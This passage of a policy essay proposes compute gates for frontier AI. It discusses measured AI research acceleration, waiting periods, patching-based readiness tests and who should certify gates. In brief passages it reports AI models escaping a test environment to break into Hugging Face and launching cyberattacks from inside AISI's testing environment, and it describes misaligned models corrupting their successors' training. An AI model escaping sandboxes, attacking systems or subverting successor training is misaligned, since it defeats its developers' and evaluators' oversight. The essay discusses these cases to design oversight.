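Counting only the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI gives a software speed-up of about 2.2x, which is above Forethought's 2x warning. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the benchmark index tracks effective compute and mixes different baseline periods. Across METR's whole range, it gives a speed-up of 1.5x to 4.3x.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

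Other evidence suggests that full automation is further away. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and does not yet make fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of research judgement in which Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher in 64 percent of 129 real sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other sessions where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. Choosing what to work on may therefore remain a human strength for longer than writing code.

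The same company's statements also show how quickly the situation changes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI was doubling the speed of its research. By November, a system card had put the acceleration at 1.7x, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A certifier that looked only at released models would have underestimated the pace.

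Nobody outside the companies publishes a regular series for these measures. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, reports that METR can no longer reliably measure the effect of AI on programmers with its old method, a controlled trial, because many developers refuse to work without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead uses Anthropic's code output to calculate that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that each new line of code is as good as an old one.

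METR is more independent than the companies, but it depends on them for access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. METR's November findings cover only one company at one point in time.

### Three ways to limit it

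Under a hard ceiling, the certifier would refuse every further compute step, however good the safety case, once a model's research ability or the measured acceleration passed a fixed value.

During a fixed waiting period, the developer could keep the new model and perhaps offer it to customers, but could not use it to improve later models.

The remaining option is to cap which models may do AI research at all. The cap can depend on a model's age, as in Westover's six-month ban, or on its capability, in which case it lasts until someone raises it. On the ladder, the certifier could allow the 3C model to do AI research only after the developer had passed the gate for 9C, because by then the certifier would have reviewed a full file on the 3C model.

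Amodei prefers a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. According to Mynavi News, for 14 days after finishing training on a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Anthropic may still use the model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe for internal use. The two weeks also give human researchers time to study the model. Amodei says in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

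Lifland uses a model to estimate how much time these periods would gain. The first milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
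| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by nearly twice that, plausibly because slower research produces weaker models, which then slow later research. If the pattern held for longer periods, a waiting period of six or seven months would delay the second milestone by a year.

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimate for the longer period assumes that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Holding back the newest AI would gain less time if a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress more than his group's model assumes.

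Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" leaves room for evasion. A developer could make five improvements of 1.25x in effective compute, none of them significant alone, that together amount to 3x, a full step. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

The length of the period matters for testing as well as for delay. Three months would be long enough for the adversarial fine-tuning and repeated attempts to break the sandbox that a certifier should want before the model works on its successors. Two weeks is enough only for a first look, and any longer test would finish after the model had started work on the next one.

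### Where a hard ceiling would go

Amodei describes AI's role in its own improvement as a broad spectrum. At one end are uses that Anthropic has had for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end are models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. Simple arithmetic shows why it is hard to pick a point between them. Suppose AI takes over a share f of research work and does it k times as fast as people do. By Amdahl's law, which says that the unautomated part limits the whole, overall research speeds up by

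1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If automated work gets done nine times as fast (k = 9), automating half the work speeds up research by 1.8x, three quarters by 3x and nine tenths by 5x. A certifier would see no event at any of these points that marks the start of automation. But each further share of automated work adds more speed than the last, so a higher ceiling is harder to enforce in time.

A ceiling at a 2x speed-up would probably be too low to allow any steps. If the calculation from METR's figures is right, Anthropic has already passed it, and a halt that left existing models in use would not bring the company back below it. A ceiling at full automation is easier to define and would still permit several steps, but it would take effect only after most of the acceleration that makes compute limits unreliable.

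The same ability speeds up safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the open alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Even so, a ceiling that kept such agents from doing safety work could prolong the dangerous period it was meant to shorten.

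Exempting safety research, as Anthropic does, has two problems. First, a misaligned model gains the most influence over its successors when developers trust it to research how to align them, which is the kind of corruption Forethought worries about. A model should therefore have to pass its alignment tests before it does safety work, and Anthropic's condition about safe internal use partly covers this. Second, the company itself decides what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches makes this criticism of the 14-day rule, and it applies equally to any ceiling with an exemption.

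Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company had reached a ceiling. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, compute data and staff for about 15 interviews, and still could not narrow its estimate of the speed-up beyond 1.3x to 3x, so a certifier using a 2x ceiling would have had no clear answer. Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a certifier would need to see all of it.

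Compliance with a waiting period or a cap on models is much easier to check than the speed of research. The certifier needs to know which model answered each request from research staff, and the company's servers can record that. If developers already logged every job on their chips for a compute-share rule, as Dean and Larsen propose, the certifier could use the same log to check whether a barred model had worked on pretraining code. A determined company could still cheat, as it could under a compute-share rule.

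A single ceiling therefore seems unsuitable for the early steps, and a rule with two levels would be more workable. At a measured 2x software speed-up, the certifier would refuse further compute steps until the developer had Forethought's protections in place. The developer has the burden of proof, so the certifier would treat uncertain results as having reached 2x. At full automation without human understanding, the certifier would refuse further steps regardless of the safety case. Waiting periods of about three months would apply from the first level onwards.

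The lower level would already apply to Anthropic. Security against a well-resourced state means at least RAND's level 4, so the first compute step would probably have to wait until that security was in place, even if every biological and cyber capability test fell below its ceiling.

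## Should society's defences be a condition for more powerful models?

Strong security can keep a model inside the company that built it, but it cannot stop others from building a similar one later. A developer could meet every other requirement for approval while hospitals, power companies and software projects remained vulnerable to attack by that kind of model. Approval could therefore also require evidence about society's defences, such as how quickly operators of critical systems install fixes, or whether health authorities would notice an unusual outbreak.

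*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such preparations adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. It divides them into avoidance, which discourages attempts to cause harm; defence, which makes those attempts fail; and remedy, which limits the damage. The table applies these categories to two threats. Its biology examples come from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who offers them only as a sketch.

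| Type of measure | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Finding and patching software flaws | Disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid | Factories that can quickly produce more vaccines |

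### How much time there is

As algorithms and chips improve, reaching any given level of ability gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues note that two years after GPT-3, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

For this reason Toner thinks that trying to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading is the wrong goal. The controls would have to cover ever smaller computers and would become more invasive and less effective. She suggests using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a capability and when it is widely available.

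Society has roughly until open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, catch up with the best closed models to prepare its defences. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind, and AISI's cyber tests put the lag at four to seven months.

Let F be the time between a clear forecast and the first model with the ability, L the lag before the ability spreads, and D the time that defenders need. Society is ready in time if

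F + L ≥ D

If operators need 16 months to replace old equipment and the lag is four months, someone has to foresee the danger a year before the first capable model exists. A gate can help by making developers forecast the next model's abilities before training it. If training and testing took three months and the lag lasted another four, the certifier could let training begin with seven months of defensive work left. But theft of the model would end the lag at once, so the certifier should count those four months only if the weights are well protected.

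Refusing a step gives defenders little extra time to prepare for abilities that the best models already have, because other developers can still reach today's level under the existing limit, and better algorithms reduce the compute they need. Refusal does delay the next set of abilities, so that defenders do not have to deal with both sets at once.

### What happened when defenders went first

In 2026 developers tried to give defenders a head start. On 7 April Anthropic began giving organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview through *Project Glasswing* (2026), while withholding the model from the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group in Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. In November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak customers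 GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes.

Anthropic has since widened its programme, which now has three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The tiers cover defensive work, authorised attack testing, and tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic vets members of the third tier together with the US government.

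The models found flaws much faster than people fixed them.

| What the figures cover | Flaws found | Fixes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scans of open-source software, to 22 May | 23,019 candidates | 97 | Outsiders had reviewed only 1,900 |
| The same scans, to 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | Includes duplicates and unchecked findings |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic, reported in October | about 135,000 verified | over 9,300 patches | Partner figures from only 33 organisations |

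The figures for May come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and those for November from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number of patches in the last row comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. One patch can fix several flaws, so more flaws may have been fixed than that row shows.

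Between September and November, Anthropic's public ledger gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes, according to the security company VulnCheck. The ledger is probably missing some fixes, because VulnCheck counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, more than twice the number listed as fixed in the ledger. Even so, the backlog is growing. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between early August and early November, with most of these findings still open.

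Much of the delay comes from checking reports, and false alarms take time from people who could be fixing real flaws. Outside firms confirmed about 91 percent of the findings they reviewed in the spring, but these were probably not a random sample. Of eight published flaws that Mythos rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities.

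Organisations with enough staff did much better. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which suggests that money and engineers can clear a backlog. Some money is now available. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes a $1 billion OpenAI programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

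So far, VulnCheck has found attackers exploiting only two of these 442 flaws. That is reassuring, but the count covers only published flaws.

### A criterion for software

Readiness is easiest to test in cybersecurity, because patches leave records. The share of critical systems with no serious flaw left open past a deadline is a better measure than the share of known flaws that maintainers have fixed, because an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and each has a 90 percent chance of having been fixed, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are fixed is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. At 99 percent per flaw, it is about 82 percent.

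The deadline for fixing flaws should be no longer than open-weight models' lag behind the most advanced models. If that lag is four months, people might have two weeks to verify a flaw, six to write and test the fix and eight to install it, for a total of 16 weeks. Installation needs its own deadline because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000.

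For the step from C to 3C, a certifier could proceed as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. It lists critical systems, including both widely used software and the installations of power, water, hospital and payment operators.
2. It draws a random sample of 400 and has the best approved model scan them with a fixed budget.
3. Independent experts verify the findings and rate how serious they are.
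4. After 16 weeks, it counts the systems on which no verified high-severity or critical flaw remains.
5. The condition is met if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is above 80 percent.

If 340 of the 400 systems passed, the interval would be about 81 to 88 percent, which would just meet the condition. If 85 of 100 passed, the interval would be 76 to 91 percent and the condition would not be met. The fixed budget matters because without it, anyone involved could improve the result by looking for fewer flaws. An operator that could not patch an old machine could disconnect it instead.

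A good result on a test of society's defences would show that people repair flaws quickly, but not that few are left. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported in November that Mozilla had classified all 81 flaws as high severity, although several generations of AI models had already helped harden the browser. A stronger model will probably find more, so repair speed is a more useful measure than the number of flaws left.

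Biology would need other tests. The certifier could place disguised orders for harmless stand-ins for dangerous DNA and count how many suppliers filled them. Stockpiles, surveillance networks and vaccine factories can take years to build, far longer than a four-month lag, so work on them has to start well before the gate. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

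Institutions' ability to adjust is much harder to score. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of labour-market disruption leading to instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. This is a serious concern, but without an agreed measure of it, a certifier could use it to refuse anyone. Governments should monitor it outside the approval process until there is a test.

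### Nobody owns the condition

A developer controls its own safeguards, but it cannot install updates on a hospital's computers. If approval strictly depended on society's defences, a careful company might wait for years because other people had not done their work. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to reduce smoking after its harms were well known. A developer cannot remove the three obstacles to adaptation they name: a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination.

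The condition is just as likely to fail by never being met, in which case governments that wanted the benefits of stronger AI would get used to waiving it. If the condition applied internationally, a country could also leave its own systems unpatched to hold back its rivals.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, partly so that "societal structures" can keep up. It adds that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A general requirement that society be ready includes none of these rules.

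The condition would be more workable if it were split between the developer and those responsible for repairs. The developer would have to do what is within its control, such as giving defenders early access, paying people to verify its findings and sending maintainers tested patches instead of raw reports. If it failed to do so, it could not take the next step. Governments and operators would be responsible for the repair rate, and a poor result could delay the step by up to, say, six months. After that, the certifier could let the developer proceed but would have to publish the result and its reasons. The limit would prevent one country or one slow industry from stopping the programme. A government could wait out the six months, but defenders would still have gained that time.

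### Little protection against loss of control

Toner limits her argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if rapid AI progress created several new threats within a few years.

Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles, requiring human approval of important decisions, auditing, and removing AI decision-makers that cause harm. These measures work only while people can still notice a problem and reverse it.

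Patched software would hinder a model that escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face, but it would do nothing to stop a model from corrupting the training of its successor inside the company. The certifier should therefore not accept better public defences as a reason to raise a ceiling on automated AI research or to excuse weak evidence of alignment. OpenAI's idea that limits on superintelligence could loosen as human capabilities grow needs the same restriction, because people can become better at stopping hackers without becoming better at overseeing AI.

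### Do defenders need stronger models first?

If better defences require stronger models, making those defences a condition for the models would be circular. The Firefox result supports this objection, since GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws that earlier models had missed. An attacker with an equally strong model might have found them first.

But for most software, the main difficulty is now patching flaws rather than finding them, as Anthropic itself says. In a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders that Help Net Security describes, 37 percent said the biggest barrier to securing their software suppliers was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11 percent planned to invest next in more detection. A stronger model could help by writing and checking fixes, and GPT-6 Cyber proposed some of the Firefox patches, but operators would still have to test and install them.

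Defenders can also get better tools without an increase in training compute. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, a specially trained version of Astra, does better than the original on most cyber tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of GPT-6 Cyber's search for flaws in the Linux kernel at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 potential flaws it covered. The total is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

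Defenders may be limited more by their access to models than by the models' strength. Some security researchers complain that restrictions on OpenAI's tier for defenders leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The certifier could require that, before a developer applies for 3C, it offer its best model at C, with the cyber restrictions lifted, to every vetted operator on the list of critical systems.

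## Who should certify that a gate has been passed?

A capability ceiling or a patching test matters only if someone competent checks it and can refuse approval. Four kinds of body could do this: the developer itself, a licensed private auditor, a national evaluator, or an international organisation. Each lacks something another has, so they will probably have to split the work.

### What each candidate can do

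The developer knows its model best, but it loses money for every month that a gate stays closed.

Private auditors could check the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes accredited auditors with access to a company's confidential information, and defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out any serious deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. An international gate would need the highest level, because rival governments would worry most about a developer that cheats with its own government's help.

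Because companies usually pay their auditors, they may be able to shop for a lenient one. If each of four auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of passing a weak file, a developer that may ask all four and report only the best result has a 59 percent chance of passing. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. A certifier could go further and assign auditors by lot.

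National evaluators have government backing and can work with classified information. The American evaluator, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is the access a capability test needs.

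CAISSI is more independent of the AI companies than of the US government. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISSI renegotiated earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that rests on voluntary agreements and includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. China would have little reason to accept CAISSI as the sole judge of American models.

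The UK's AISI has tested many of the strongest models, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Mowshowitz points out in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that AISI first tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that differed substantially from the final one. A certificate should therefore name one exact model by its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Evaluators also need good containment of their own. The policy writer Anton Leicht says in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's systems have launched cyberattacks from inside AISI's testing environments.

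An international body could represent all sides, and a treaty could give it a veto. But it would start without staff, tools or confidential information, and its members would be reluctant to share their own.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Highest | None | Protects its own secrets | Its own runs only |
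| Private auditor | Whatever the contract allows | High, but few people | Weak if the company pays or chooses it | Trade secrets, rarely state secrets | None without a law |
| National evaluator | By voluntary agreement so far | High in cybersecurity and biology | From companies, but not from its government | Can hold classified information | None without a law |
| International body | Whatever states grant | Would have to build it | Balanced among its members | Weakest, since members are rivals | Only by treaty |

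### What aviation learned from the 737 MAX

Amodei often compares AI with aircraft. In June he wrote that frontier models, "like airplanes", should be tested and audited before release (quoted in Turan (2026), *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*), and named the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example. The FAA is a useful model partly because of its best-known failure.

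The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the certification work. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX, which had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

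Delegation saved the FAA labour but made it dependent on Boeing to report important changes. The engineers who acted for the FAA were still Boeing employees, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. A compute gate would face the same pressures, and AI models change faster than aircraft. A developer could submit honest test results for its model at C, then improve the scaffold or add training before the certifier decides. The developer should therefore have to report every material change and repeat the affected tests.

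The comparison with aviation understates the risk from AI in one respect, because regulators could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, but nobody could recall a stolen model.

Aviation authorities also share certification work. Under agreements between countries, one authority accepts much of another's work and reviews selected points instead of starting again. This saves years of duplicate testing, but it depends on trust between the authorities. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, and European regulators did so in January 2021 after their own review. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

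Mutual recognition was therefore a default that each country could suspend. National AI evaluators could copy this by accepting one another's results when the tests follow an agreed protocol, while keeping the right to retest. But aviation authorities had decades of common standards behind their agreements, and AI evaluators would start with almost none.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic gives other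 evaluators less access under two lower tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)), but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR, one of the outside evaluators, can only publish what it finds. Anthropic also chose METR, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the conditions rule out a stake in the company or financial dependence on it. The METR team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

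Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. The first two matter little at a gate, but a certifier needs architectural details to estimate effective compute, which depends on how efficiently a design uses its operations. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors. According to Clubic, it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. At a gate, the certifier would have to decide whether they do.

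OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR assesses alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
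- Goodfire studies models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is useful work, and METR's part comes close to what a gate needs, since it concerns a training run instead of a finished product. But the access is narrower than the "employee level" access Altman promised in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI often approves research team members and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers all four assessors good choices and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced, but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge.

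Time also limits what a certifier can check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, half the three months that a round of adversarial fine-tuning might need. After the Hugging Face incident in July, outside researchers had only six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A certifier that had to work this way would be relying on AI agents for much of its evaluation of other AI systems.

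### What could stop a training run in 2026

None of these evaluators can stop a training run. At most, they can embarrass a company or persuade its managers, and most laws and agreements on outside testing can do no more.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, asks for four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies' auditors could therefore each use a different standard, and a board committee that receives a bad report is still part of the company. President Trump has since set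 up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend a federal response (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

Anthropic has proposed going further. Its June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, qualified third parties would have to test models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model. In November Amodei proposed extending the blocking power to training and use inside companies, in a passage that Lifland quotes and supports. This would let the agency stop a training run, but it is still only a proposal.

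American states have been more cautious. The Decoder counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic supported, and a disclosure requirement does not make a developer wait for permission. Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers who chose to take part get some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Either bill could help build a profession of auditors who could certify that a gate has been passed.

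Rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits is risky because it gives developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and strongly endorses Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Passing a gate should not shield a developer either, since a certificate covers only what the certifier knew.

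Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice are expected to use qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception would defeat the purpose of a gate, because a developer that cannot find an evaluator should have to wait.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists independent assessment among its four safeguards and reports that AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for discussion. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups drafted principles for each country to put into effect (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza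 de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). This approach could produce a common test protocol, but it would not give the countries a shared veto.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six embedded evaluators | No, but METR can publish |
| OpenAI's pilot | Four assessors with agreed access | No |
| CAISSI and AISI tests | National evaluators, by agreement | No |
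| White House accord | Each company's chosen auditor and board committee | Only if the company stops itself |
| Amodei's proposals | Licensed testers and a government agency | Yes, if they became law |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public, through disclosure | No |
| California SB 813 | Designated private certifiers | No |
| California AB 1405 | The state, as registrar of auditors | No |
| EU Code | External evaluators | No, although the Commission can restrict a model's sale |
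| British G20 proposal | Independent experts, under national rules | No |

### The fear of arbitrary refusals

Governments can already block AI models in other ways. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a jailbreak of Fable. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, a user asked Fable to fix some code, and it found security flaws that an attacker could exploit. Two other models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same flaws. The administration wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before the model returned. Mowshowitz considers this impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code can also recognise it.

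If his account is right, the government had no fixed ceiling, treated similar models differently and set a condition that the developer could not meet. A single written ceiling for all applicants would have prevented most of this. Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI for security reasons, and fears that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that also distribute some of the power. For similar reasons, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, advises against any new regulatory apparatus that governments are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

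Companies have an interest in making it too hard for a certifier to refuse approval. Anthropic publicly supports a blocking power, but its critic Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the company's leaked draft bill seems to set "an enormously high bar" for the executive to use one. If Calvin is right, a developer's lawyers could keep a dangerous run going while the government gathered proof.

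A compute gate can protect developers without this drawback. The certifier would have to give written reasons within a fixed period, say 60 days, and an independent panel would hear appeals. The limit would stay unchanged during the appeal. In June the government interrupted services that customers were already using, but a developer refused at a gate has not yet started training and can keep selling its existing models. Slow, careful procedures are therefore much less disruptive for everyone before a run than after a release.

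### Dividing the work

Two rules give a workable way to divide responsibility for certification. Nobody should judge evidence they produced, and nobody whose income depends on the developer should hold the deciding vote. The table applies these rules to the five parts of the gate file.

| Part of the file | Produces the evidence | Repeats or inspects it | Judges it | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
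| Measured capability | Developer | National evaluators, with fine-tuning access | Joint panel of experts | Either national evaluator, by showing a score above the ceiling |
| Safety margin | Developer, through forecasts | National evaluators, using past forecast errors | International body, which sets the margin in advance | International body |
| Safety evidence | Developer | Private auditors working inside the company | Joint panel of experts | Joint panel |
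| Protections in place | Developer | Auditors, plus government teams that simulate theft | National regulator | National regulator |
| Signatures | Named executive | Auditors, who check what the executive had seen | International body | International body |

Private auditors do much of the inspection but cannot approve a run, so a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. They are well suited to reviewing safety evidence, which takes months of reading logs and talking to staff. METR already worked somewhat like this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which marks where METR's verdict on Anthropic's February report relied on nonpublic evidence.

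National evaluators would run the capability tests because they can keep dangerous results secret. National regulators would judge the protections because only a state is likely to have people who can imitate a state's spies. But each regulator would have the strongest reason to be lenient with its own country's companies, so the other side would need evidence that the regulator had done its job, such as a summary of the simulated attacks and how many succeeded.

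Secrecy is harder to manage when a test is classified. Suppose American experts want to test whether a Chinese model can help design a new weapon. They will not show China the questions, while China will not hand over the model's weights. Both sides could inspect a sealed computer, then load the model and the questions separately. The computer would return only the score and then wipe itself. This would protect both secrets if the computer worked as intended, but nobody could examine a surprising result in detail. Each side could therefore treat a high score as a warning and follow it with harmless proxy tasks that everyone may see.

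### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose an American developer applies to go from C to 3C. American and Chinese evaluators both test its best model on a simulated cyberattack. The model passes only if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is below 50 percent.

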